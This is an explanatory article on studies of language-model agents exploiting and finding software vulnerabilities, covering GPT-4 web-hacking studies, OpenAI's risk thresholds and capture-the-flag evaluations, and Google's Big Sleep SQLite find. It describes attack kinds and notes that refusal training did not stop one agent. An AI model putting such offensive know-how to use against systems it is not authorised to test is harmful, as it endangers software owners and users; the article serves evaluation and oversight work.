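# Vulnerability-finding skills that outside researchers found in released language models

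## What does it mean for a model to find a vulnerability, and how do developers test for it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read and write program code. Some mistakes in code let a stranger break into the machine that runs it. A model that can spot these mistakes helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore test new models for hacking ability before release and publish a summary of the results. Since 2024, academics, independent researchers and security firms have shown that models already on sale could exploit known flaws, or find unknown ones, in software that millions of people use.

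Some of these results looked like refutations of what the developer had published. Whether they were depends on which task the model performed and on what exactly the developer had claimed, and news reports tend to blur both. (An outside researcher, in what follows, is someone who took no part in the developer's own assessment before release.)

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the CVE catalogue

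A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of one.

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, had a vulnerability known as Heartbleed from March 2012 to April 2014. Anyone could send an OpenSSL server a short message, overstate its length, and get back the message plus up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. Heartbleed's official label is CVE-2014-0160, after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number and a short description. Security people call an entry in the catalogue "a CVE".

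A zero-day is a vulnerability that a program's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. After a vulnerability is published, a fix usually follows, but many system owners install it late or never. A published vulnerability that is still unpatched on some systems is called a one-day. Heartbleed was a zero-day for two years and remained a one-day long after it was published.

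This difference matters a lot when measuring a model, because the catalogue entry for a one-day may describe the flaw and roughly where it is, leaving only the exploit to build. No such description exists for a zero-day, so the model has to find the flaw itself.

### Four tasks that go by one name

"The model found a vulnerability" can describe at least four different achievements, and Heartbleed serves to tell them apart.

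To test recognition, someone gives the model the few dozen lines of code that process the message and asks whether anything is wrong with them. That person has already done most of the searching by choosing those lines.

In search, the model gets all of OpenSSL, hundreds of thousands of lines, with no assurance that it contains a vulnerability. False alarms matter a great deal here. If a program has 10,000 functions and the model wrongly flags one in a hundred, a human has to read about 100 false reports to find the real one.

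Proving a vulnerability means producing an input that makes the program visibly misbehave, most often by crashing. Anyone can reproduce the crash, so they can confirm that the report isn't a false alarm.

Exploitation turns the misbehaviour into something an attacker wants, such as stolen data or control of the machine. Modern operating systems have protections against this step, and many crashes never become exploits.

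Difficulty tends to rise in this order, but exploiting a one-day with a helpful description can be easier than searching a large program with no leads. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, places detecting weaknesses under vulnerability discovery and management, but developing exploits under offensive security.

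Many of the flaws in the cases ahead are memory errors, a hazard of C and C++, which make the programmer keep track of memory. In a buffer error, a program reads or writes outside a block of memory it has set aside (the buffer). Reading past the end can leak data, as in Heartbleed, and writing past it can overwrite values that control what the program does next.

A use-after-free is a memory error in which a program uses memory it has already freed. By then the memory may hold other data, and an attacker who can choose that data may be able to change what the program does. These errors are hard to spot when reading code because the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it again may be in different files, or may run at the same time in different parts of the program.

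The established automatic method for finding such errors is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing requires little understanding of the code, and the input that causes a crash proves that the error exists. But it does poorly on flaws that only a rare combination of inputs or events will trigger, so a flaw that a model finds in a heavily fuzzed program is more interesting than the same flaw in a neglected one.

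### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response. Searching for a vulnerability, proving it exists and exploiting it require more than that, and nearly all serious work on these tasks uses an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a debugger. In the cycle Nie and colleagues describe, the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, reasons about the result and decides on the next step. An agent looking for a memory error might open a file, guess where the error is, write a test input, run the program, read the crash report and repeat the process dozens of times.

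The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and checks. It can be a few hundred lines that pass commands to a terminal, or an elaborate system in which one copy of the model plans, others search and another tries to refute what they report. The same review criticizes researchers for using the word "agent" for everything in that range, which makes their results hard to compare. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and choosing a good scaffold is a large part of it. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, so two teams can test the same model with different scaffolds and correctly report very different numbers.

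### How developers test before release

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, a staged hacking exercise in which the model proves it has succeeded by finding a hidden text string. Human hackers have long competed in these exercises. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web-browsing research agent, sorts its tasks by competition level (high school, collegiate and professional) and lists vulnerability identification and exploitation as the skill they all measure. The targets include web applications, compiled programs and cryptographic schemes.

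Scoring is easy and unambiguous because the agent either produces the string or does not. But the task designer has planted a flaw, usually in a system far smaller than OpenSSL, and the agent knows that a way in exists. A high score is evidence that the agent can prove and exploit a flaw in a small target. Any score, high or low, is much weaker evidence of how well the agent can search for flaws in a large real program.

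A further problem with published tasks is that their solutions circulate on the web. OpenAI found that a browsing model could look up the flag, or find a partial write-up while searching for something else. It responded by working on ways to block sites that contain answers and on new tasks that it never publishes.

Developers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out a long, multi-step attack. The model typically starts with access to one machine and has to move through others to reach a goal, such as a particular database. A range doesn't necessarily test whether the model can discover new weaknesses, since the builders usually install known ones.

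Results on either test depend on how many tries the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a hypothetical task on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 92% chance in fifty. Someone who sees only the 5% figure would think the model nearly incapable, even though an attacker who can afford fifty runs would nearly always succeed.

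The formula applies to one task at a time. A task with p = 0 stays unsolved however large k becomes, so using the average p for a set of tasks will not give the right pass@k for the set. The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The string makes this automatic in a capture-the-flag task, but after fifty attempts to find a vulnerability in real code, somebody may have to check fifty reports by hand.

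Small sets of tasks also make scores noisier. OpenAI warned that the confidence intervals around its pass@1 scores can be too narrow when the set is small, because they reflect only the variation between attempts at the same tasks, not the variation in difficulty between tasks.

### What a system card reports and what a threshold claims

When developers release a model, they report their safety tests in a document called a system card. The card for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, is typical. OpenAI tested the model for disallowed content, false statements, and resistance to attempts to talk it out of its restrictions. It also rated the model on four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cybersecurity, which it rated "Low".

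That "Low" is relative to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are detailed accounts of who might attack what, and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where a model's help would make a real difference. A threshold therefore concerns real-world harm, and a skill counts towards it to the extent that lacking the skill holds attackers back.

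OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's cybersecurity risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safety measures in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no operational part, and reworded the definitions of High and Critical.

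| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Useful to attackers, if at all, only for non-programming work such as translation; cannot meaningfully carry out elements of an operation, such as turning a known exploit into an attack | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes operators markedly more productive (for example, more than twice as fast) at key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack | Dropped |
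| High | With tools and no human help, finds and develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets; or, given a detailed strategy, carries out whole operations unaided | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole operations automatically against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by both finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities automatically |
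| Critical | With tools and no human help, finds and develops working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects; or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | The same two alternatives, except that the zero-day exploits need only cover many hardened, real-world critical systems |

"Hardened" means that the owner has taken deliberate steps to resist attack. OpenAI's 2023 example of a high-value exploit was taking over an iPhone without any action by the victim, which is among the hardest kinds of exploit to develop. The 2025 wording of High looks easier to meet, since "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" cover far more software than that example, but it also leaves more to judgement.

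In the 2023 version, the company attached a remark to the Low level: "We exclude vulnerability discovery". It reasoned that harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target, not from identifying individual flaws. Under that policy, a model could be rather good at recognition, or even search, and still rate Low. The 2025 version includes discovery under High, but coupled with exploitation.

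Under the 2025 rules, a model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a model rated Critical needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change again, but at the time the company was still judging its newest model against the Critical threshold.

The other two developers organise their assessments differently. Anthropic presents its assessments in Risk Reports, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for the reports' contents, timing and external review. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes cyber among its capability levels for misuse, and Google DeepMind (2025) reserves the term "Critical Capability Level" for threats that warrant its most rigorous governance and mitigation.

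OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers and sets a score for each test in advance as a warning sign. If the model stays under those scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. Deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations, is optional. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

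A developer that places a model below High has judged, from the evidence it gathered, that the model does not remove the bottlenecks that hold back large-scale attacks. The model may still be able to find vulnerabilities. For example, the rating could still be correct if the model found a genuine zero-day in a widely used program in one run out of fifty, with an expert sifting the reports and no exploit produced. If an outsider got the same model to find such flaws routinely and build working exploits for them with no expert involved, the rating would be in doubt.

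## Could GPT-4 exploit published vulnerabilities, and had OpenAI expected it?

Between February and June 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three studies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, hacked websites and other software with no human help. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, 2023), it also published its own account of the model's hacking ability. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the dispute over it has ended.

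### What OpenAI had said

In the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "doesn't improve upon existing tools for reconnaissance, vulnerability exploitation, and network navigation", and that existing tools did better at complex work such as identifying new vulnerabilities. It attributed these limitations to the model's tendency to make things up and its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. But OpenAI said GPT-4 could draft phishing emails, explain some vulnerabilities and speed up chores such as reading audit logs.

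OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test GPT-4. They found that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in the context window, but that it "performed poorly at building exploits" for vulnerabilities that had been identified. In one example in the card, the released model identifies five weaknesses in a short program, including a database query that an attacker could tamper with.

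The cybersecurity section has no scores, task count or description of tools. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes tests of GPT-4 as an agent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the model in a loop that let it run code, to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. Another tester connected it to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool. OpenAI describes no such setup for the hacking tests, so the security experts may just have pasted code into a chat window and read the replies. OpenAI also warned that its testers had used early versions of the model and that the card was not comprehensive, and said it expected to learn more after release.

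OpenAI had therefore made two different claims. An outsider could refute the claim that GPT-4 is poor at building exploits by getting it to build some. To refute the claim that GPT-4 doesn't improve on existing tools, the outsider would also have to run those tools on the same targets and find that they did worse. There was no Low or Medium rating to refute, because OpenAI didn't publish the first version of its Preparedness Framework until nine months after GPT-4's release.

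### Test websites, February 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, began with websites that they had built themselves and planted with 15 vulnerabilities. Three kinds of web flaw recur in all of the group's work:

- SQL injection: a visitor types database commands into a form, and the site's database carries them out.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): an attacker plants a script on a page, and other visitors' browsers run it.
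- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request that the user never intended.

The agent had a web browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. Standard software kits handled most of the integration, so the scaffold needed as few as 85 lines of code. The researchers told the agent to hack the site but didn't tell it what the flaw was. They gave it five attempts per flaw, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

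GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once (73.3%) and succeeded in 42.7% of individual attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, exploited only one, a SQL injection. Eight models that anyone could download exploited none, mostly because they could not operate the tools. One SQL injection took GPT-4 38 actions, not counting false starts, because the agent had to work out how the database was organised before it could extract anything.

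Much of GPT-4's success depended on the scaffold. When Fang and colleagues removed either the documents or the detailed instructions, GPT-4 exploited none of the flaws they had classed as hard. With the weakest set-up, its success rate fell to 13%. They also suspected that GPT-4 had a perfect record on basic SQL injection and CSRF because it had seen those attacks many times in training.

The agent did much worse on real websites. The researchers picked about 50 that looked old and neglected, and the agent found one XSS flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

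OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, but Fang and colleagues reported that its public interface did nothing to stop their agent. They told OpenAI before publishing.

Security researcher Chris Rohlf criticized the study in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He pointed out that established tools such as sqlmap and Burp had been finding and exploiting the same kinds of flaw for years by trying many inputs, and that the researchers had not run any of them for comparison. The researchers had also published almost nothing about the test websites, so no one could judge how hard they were. He thought that finding one harmless flaw in 50 hand-picked real sites was the more telling result.

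Rohlf was right about the comparison. The February study is decent evidence that GPT-4 with tools could build simple exploits, a task OpenAI's experts had found it bad at, but it is no evidence against OpenAI's claim that existing tools worked just as well.

### Fifteen published vulnerabilities, April 2024

Two months later the group moved from planted flaws to real ones, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They took 14 of their 15 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue. The other, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper and exploits how an online shop's database handles simultaneous requests. Thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

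Most of the 15 flaws were in web software, such as WordPress plugins and a ticket-reservation system. Others were in a Python package and a program that runs containers, the sealed-off compartments in which many companies run their software. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers considered only open-source software, and only flaws that they could reproduce on their own machines. This excluded many catalogue entries that are too vague to reproduce or concern software that no longer installs properly.

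The agent was again simple, at 91 lines of code including debugging. It could browse web pages, use a terminal, search the web, create and edit files, and run code. Its instructions were about a thousand tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and told it to be creative and not give up. Unlike in February, the agent received the CVE description of the flaw it was meant to exploit.

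The researchers tried ten models in this scaffold: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight downloadable ones, including three sizes of Llama 2. They also ran two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, on the flaws those tools could handle.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (86.7%) at least once in five attempts. News reports and later papers round this to 87%. Across all attempts, it succeeded 40% of the time. The other nine models and both tools exploited none of the vulnerabilities.

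GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the vulnerabilities. One was in a web application whose menus the agent could not operate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

#### Two sums

The average attempt cost $3.52 in fees to OpenAI. At a 40% success rate, one success takes 2.5 attempts on average, so each working exploit cost

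$3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80

Fang and colleagues compared the agent's cost of $8.80 per exploit with $25 for a human expert who earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour per vulnerability, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper. The half hour is an estimate, and an expert who needed less than about eleven minutes would have been cheaper than the agent. The $8.80 is also an average across the whole set, and spending more might not have produced an exploit for either of the two flaws that GPT-4 failed to exploit.

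The other sum concerns the gap between 40% and 86.7%. If every flaw had offered the same 40% chance on each attempt, the pass@k formula would give

1 - 0.6^5 = 92%

The observed figure is lower because success was uneven. GPT-4 never exploited two of the flaws, so all its successes came from the other 13. The researchers did not publish a success rate for each flaw in April, but they did in February, and those rates were also uneven. GPT-4 exploited two of the planted flaws on every attempt, three once in five attempts, and four never. If every flaw had had the same 42.7% chance of being exploited on each attempt, the pass@5 rate would have been 94%, but it was 73.3%.

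"GPT-4 can exploit 87% of published vulnerabilities" misdescribes the result, because the percentage refers to 15 flaws chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce, and GPT-4 was more likely to fail than to succeed on any given attempt.

#### Without the description

Fang and colleagues then withheld the CVE description, so the agent had to find each flaw before exploiting it. The share of flaws it exploited in at least one of five attempts fell from 87% to 7%, or one out of 15.

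The agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases (33.3%) but could exploit only one of those five. It typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it, without going back to consider others. It took almost as many actions without the description as with it (21.3 on average against 24.3), which suggests that it was running out of space in its context window. The researchers blamed this limit, as OpenAI had a year earlier, and guessed that separate agents for planning and for each type of attack would help.

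They also reported that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. But the paper counts 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. The researchers may have mistakenly divided by nine, the number of these flaws that GPT-4 exploited when given the description, since five out of nine is 55.6%. If the agent identified five of the 11, the correct figure would be 45%.

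#### Which GPT-4?

Fang and colleagues did not say which version of GPT-4 they used in their April study. They quoted OpenAI's prices for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with a larger context window: $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. In their June study, they named GPT-4 Turbo. The model in the April study was very probably not the one that OpenAI's experts had tested before March 2023, and a larger context window would have eased one of the two limitations that OpenAI had named.

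"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as 6 November 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo that day, so the researchers may have mistaken a launch date for a cutoff. This would make little difference, because the 11 flaws they counted as later than the cutoff all became public on or after 31 January 2024. Even a version with training data up to December 2023, such as the one in the June study, would not have been trained on them. GPT-4 exploited nine of these 11, so it could hardly have been reproducing memorized exploits.

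It could, however, have looked them up.

### Rohlf's objection

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, noticed that the list of tools included web search. He easily found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities himself, because the official US vulnerability database linked to each exploit. Most were a few lines long. For the ticket-reservation system, an attacker only had to visit a particular address and read the secret key it returned.

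He concluded that GPT-4 had shown it could find and combine existing material. In his view this was useful automation, but not the "emergent capability" the researchers had suggested. He thought a proper test would give the model the description but no internet access. He tried this with one flaw, apparently the one in the container software. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits contained.

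Rohlf also objected to the secrecy. Fang and colleagues had withheld their instructions to the agent, its code and its outputs, so nobody could check whether it had copied the exploits. They had written that OpenAI explicitly asked them not to release the instructions to the wider public, and they offered to share the instructions on request. Rohlf thought the secrecy protected nobody, since attackers probably had similar tools already.

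How much of this can the April data answer?

The knowledge cutoff rules out memory as an explanation for the agent's success, but not search. The drop from 87% to 7% when the description was removed doesn't show whether the agent relied on search either. The agent may have needed the description to understand the flaw or to know what to search for, and either would explain the drop.

One detail leans Rohlf's way. When the agent identified five flaws on its own, it exploited only one of them, but when it had descriptions, it exploited 13 of 15. If the description had merely pointed out the flaw, an agent that had already found the flaw should have done about as well without it. So the description must have supplied something more, and a lead to a public exploit would fit. (It could also be that the agent had used up its context window by the time it found the flaw, or that the descriptions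 contained useful details of their own.)

Other results weaken the strongest version of Rohlf's argument. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and he found public exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which he had found none. GPT-3.5 and the eight downloadable models ran in the same scaffold, with the same description, and failed every time. Even if all the exploits were easy to find online, these models still failed to find one, adapt it and run it against a live target. GPT-4 was more capable, though its advantage may have been in handling tools more than in understanding vulnerabilities.

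Either a list of the agent's web searches or a repeat of the experiment with web search turned off would have resolved most of this. The repeat would have cost about $264, at the reported $3.52 for each of 75 attempts.

The April study compared GPT-4 with existing tools better than February's had, because it included ZAP and Metasploit, which both scored zero. But several of the flaws were of kinds that neither tool can handle, and the researchers said that these scanners cannot exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. They still had not tried sqlmap or Burp, which Rohlf had named in February. The results made OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools doubtful for this set of flaws, but did not refute it.

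Rohlf also wrote that there was "still little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. That was a fair assessment in April 2024, but it has not been for some time. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits on its own, starting from 18 recent security patches for Firefox.

### Teams of agents, June 2024

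The group's third study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), addressed the weakness exposed in the April experiment. It divided the work among several copies of GPT-4 Turbo. A planner explored the website and decided what to try and where. A manager then chose among six specialists. Four of them each handled one kind of attack, one operated the ZAP scanner and one was a generalist. The manager could also read what a specialist had done, then have that specialist or another one try again with better instructions.

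The researchers assembled a new set of web vulnerabilities, all published after the model's training data ended. They counted 15, but their tables list only 14. Four of those had already appeared in the April study. This time the researchers checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up online.

The team of agents exploited 53% of the flaws at pass@5 and succeeded in 33.3% of individual attempts. A single GPT-4 agent without a description managed about 20% at pass@5 and about 7% per attempt, calculated from the ratios the researchers gave. ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero. Replacing the specialists with one general agent, or removing their reference documents, cut the success rate per attempt to about a quarter of what it had been.

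In one run, the team attacked a program for managing website content, to which the agents had a valid login. The manager sent in the XSS specialist three times. The first time, it logged in, listed some ideas and stopped. The second time, it exploited an XSS flaw, but not the one in the catalogue. The third time, it found and exploited the catalogued flaw as well. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times, and the CSRF specialist exploited a different catalogued flaw on its first attempt. A single agent that had settled on SQL injection at the start would probably have found nothing.

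The agents exploited about half of the flaws without descriptions or access to public exploits, which partly answers Rohlf. The researchers also ran their April agent on the new set, with descriptions. The team scored within a factor of 1.4 of that agent, which puts the April agent's score at roughly 75%. If the April agent was also banned from looking things up, GPT-4 could exploit most simple web flaws from a description alone, and Rohlf's main objection largely fails. This is uncertain because the paper describes the ban only for the specialists.

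The result remained hard for others to check. It depended heavily on the specialists' reference documents, which a later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of language models attacking Linux systems, describes as undisclosed.

#### Were they zero-days?

The vulnerabilities in the study's tables were not zero-days by the usual definition. Each has a CVE number and a publication date between 1 February and 15 May 2024, and the paper appeared in June. They were already public, but nobody had told the agents about them. Fang and colleagues defined a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the affected system, and admitted that usage varies.

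The experiment is a reasonable simulation of a zero-day attack, since the agents had to find each flaw themselves. But, as with capture-the-flag tasks, every target was sure to contain a flaw, and the researchers could check the results against a known answer.

*AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on automated security testing, makes the same point and puts "zero-day vulnerabilities" in quotation marks when it describes the study. However, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) wrongly describes the same targets as unpublished and previously unknown. A reader who relied on that survey would believe that GPT-4 was finding new vulnerabilities in mid-2024, and would judge OpenAI's 2023 statement much more harshly than the evidence warrants.

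OpenAI's statement about discovering new vulnerabilities was consistent with the three studies, in which the researchers did not report that GPT-4 had found any significant, previously unknown flaw. Its statement about exploits proved less accurate. A later version of GPT-4, in a scaffold of under a hundred lines, could exploit many simple web flaws, which nothing in the card would have led a reader to expect. OpenAI's experts probably reported accurately on the model they were given, but they do not seem to have tested it as an agent.

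### GPT-4o and the "Low" rating

OpenAI had access to all of this when it assessed GPT-4o, its next major model. The researchers had sent it the February and April results before publishing them. In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gave the model a cybersecurity rating of Low.

The rating was based on 172 capture-the-flag tasks that covered attacks on web applications, attacks on programs over a network, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) and cryptography. GPT-4o had the usual hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate tasks and 1% of the professional ones.

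The tests behind these scores and the 87% figure differed, most importantly in whether the agent knew what it was looking for. A difference in ability between the two models can't explain the gap, since OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

| Test | Agent told the flaw? | Attempts | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024: 15 published flaws | Yes | 5 | 86.7% |
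| The same flaws | No | 5 | 7% |
| Fang and colleagues, June 2024: web flaws, single agent | No | 5 | about 20% |
| The same web flaws, team of agents | No | 5 | 53% |
| Fang and colleagues, February 2024: planted flaws on test websites | No | 5 | 73.3% |
| OpenAI, August 2024: high-school tasks | No | 10 | 19% |
| Collegiate tasks | No | 10 | 0% |
| Professional tasks | No | 10 | 1% |

A single GPT-4 agent that had to find real flaws by itself succeeded on between 7% and 20% of them. GPT-4o scored in about the same range on high-school tasks. The two high single-agent scores in the table both came under easier conditions. In the April test, the agent had a description of the flaw and may also have had a public exploit. In the February test, the flaws were planted, and some were standard textbook examples.

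OpenAI may have deliberately kept such examples out of its tasks. It wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that all its collegiate and professional tasks, and most of its high-school ones, required at least two chained steps and could not be solved by copying textbook examples. The 2024 tasks may have been somewhat different. But many of the Illinois flaws would not have met this standard, including the one that an attacker could exploit just by visiting an address.

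The scaffold probably also mattered. OpenAI observed that GPT-4o often began with a sensible strategy but failed to switch when it didn't work. Fang and colleagues had described the same failure in April, and the team of agents they built to correct it raised the success rate per attempt by a factor of 4.5. OpenAI wrote that it tried various methods to bring out the model's abilities across its risk tests, but for cybersecurity it described only a single agent that could debug its own work. GPT-4o might have scored higher with a team of agents, but nobody knows by how much, because a team that does well on web flaws might not do better on cryptography.

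Scores soon improved. OpenAI later reported that o1-preview, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 50% of the high-school tasks, 25% of the collegiate tasks and 16% of the professional ones. The model had 12 attempts and 60 rounds of tool use, so a little of the gain may have come from the more generous conditions. By August 2025 OpenAI had stopped reporting the high-school tasks because they were too easy for its models.

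So the Illinois results are compatible with GPT-4o's scores, but it is less clear that they are compatible with its "Low" rating. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to reach the Medium threshold. The framework's example for Medium was more than doubling attackers' speed at work with known exploits. The Illinois agent did work very close to this in April 2024, and Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost 2.8 times as much.

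Their estimate is too weak to overturn the rating. They assumed that an expert needs half an hour per flaw, but an expert would have needed far less if Rohlf was right that a working exploit was usually one link away from the catalogue entry. But capture-the-flag scores are weak support for the rating, because they measure how well a model finds and exploits a flaw that nobody has described to it. OpenAI would have had to time people attacking with known exploits, with and without GPT-4o, to find out whether the model sped them up, and it reported no such test in its card.

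## What did Google's Big Sleep find in SQLite, and was it an outside discovery?

The Illinois researchers worked almost entirely with known flaws. In early October 2024, an agent running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found an unreported one in SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, browsers and many other products. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it. The faulty code had not yet reached an official release, so it never put users at risk.

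The agent, Big Sleep, was a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. It grew out of Naptime, an earlier Project Zero scaffold that had raised models' scores on a Meta security benchmark. In Project Zero's November 2024 account of the find, the Big Sleep team said it believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The word "exploitable" distinguishes it from a less serious memory error that a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, had found in SQLite earlier that year. That earlier find gave the Google team the idea of looking in SQLite for a worse one.

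### Variant analysis

The Big Sleep team searched SQLite using variant analysis, which means starting from a flaw that has already been fixed and looking for similar ones. This can work because a programmer may have repeated the mistake elsewhere, and because a fix may cover only the reported case. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, so the team concluded that fuzzing was missing these variants and that finding them by hand was worth an attacker's time.

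The Big Sleep team also thought variant analysis suited the models of 2024 better than open-ended search. In an open-ended search of a large program, the researcher has to decide both where to look and what to look for. Variant analysis starts with a definite theory, which the team put as "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

For SQLite, the team applied the idea loosely. It collected recent changes to the code, not only security fixes, and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent the changed lines and the programmer's note about them, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent still had to search, though the changes gave it a starting point, and nobody could be sure that there was anything to find.

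### The flaw

SQLite can treat the output of a piece of code as a table, called a "virtual table". One virtual table produces a series of numbers from a start, a stop and a step. When somebody queries it, a planning function uses an array, a row of numbered slots in memory, to record which conditions the query places on those values. Each condition comes with the number of the column it applies to.

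Every row in the table also has a built-in row number, which is not an ordinary column. SQLite marks a condition on the row number with -1 in place of a column number, so any code that handles column numbers has to check for that value. The planning function subtracted 1 without checking, as it did for the other columns, to choose a slot in the array. The result was -2, so it wrote two slots before the beginning of the array.

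This error is a stack buffer underflow. The stack is the memory where a running function keeps its temporary values, and an underflow is a write that lands before the start of a buffer. In the team's tests, the stray write replaced half of a pointer (a stored memory address) that the function was about to use. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this, though the effect would depend on how the program was compiled. The team did not report building an exploit.

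### From a vague guess to a crash

The successful run started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables. The agent read the change and guessed that the most likely mistake was in how two planning functions tracked a query's conditions. It began by reading one of those functions.

Several steps later, the agent modified a test included with the change and ran it in a debugger. The program stopped with an error because the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent identified the cause from the error message, searched the code for virtual tables that needed no extension, and chose the number series. In other runs it went straight to the number series without searching. The team attributed this to the model's existing knowledge of SQLite, which seemed to exceed their own.

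The agent then wrote a query that might trigger "incorrect constraint handling", but it didn't make clear what would be incorrect. The query took the program through the function the agent suspected and into a different one, the number series' own planning function, which mishandled the condition, and the program crashed. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. The team said this was also common when humans do variant analysis.

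The agent explained the problem well only after the crash. It traced the failure to the value -1, wrote a one-line query that triggered that case, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

The crash message helped the agent by naming the function and the broken rule. The agent received this message because the team had given it a version of SQLite with assertions switched on. An assertion is a check that stops the program when a condition that should always be true is false, and SQLite's developers had written one requiring the slot number to be between 0 and 2. A normal release build leaves the assertions out, so the program would have carried on with a damaged pointer and might have failed somewhere less informative.

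Big Sleep did two of the four tasks that people call "finding a vulnerability". It searched for the flaw, starting from a lead, and produced the proof. Humans judged whether the flaw was exploitable, and nobody reported exploiting it.

The team did not publish how many changes it tried, how many runs failed, how many false reports the agent produced or what the work cost. Fang and colleagues had at least given a success rate and a price per attempt. The SQLite result is solid evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a flaw of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

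### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, so fuzzing should already have found a flaw that a one-line query can trigger. The team investigated why it hadn't.

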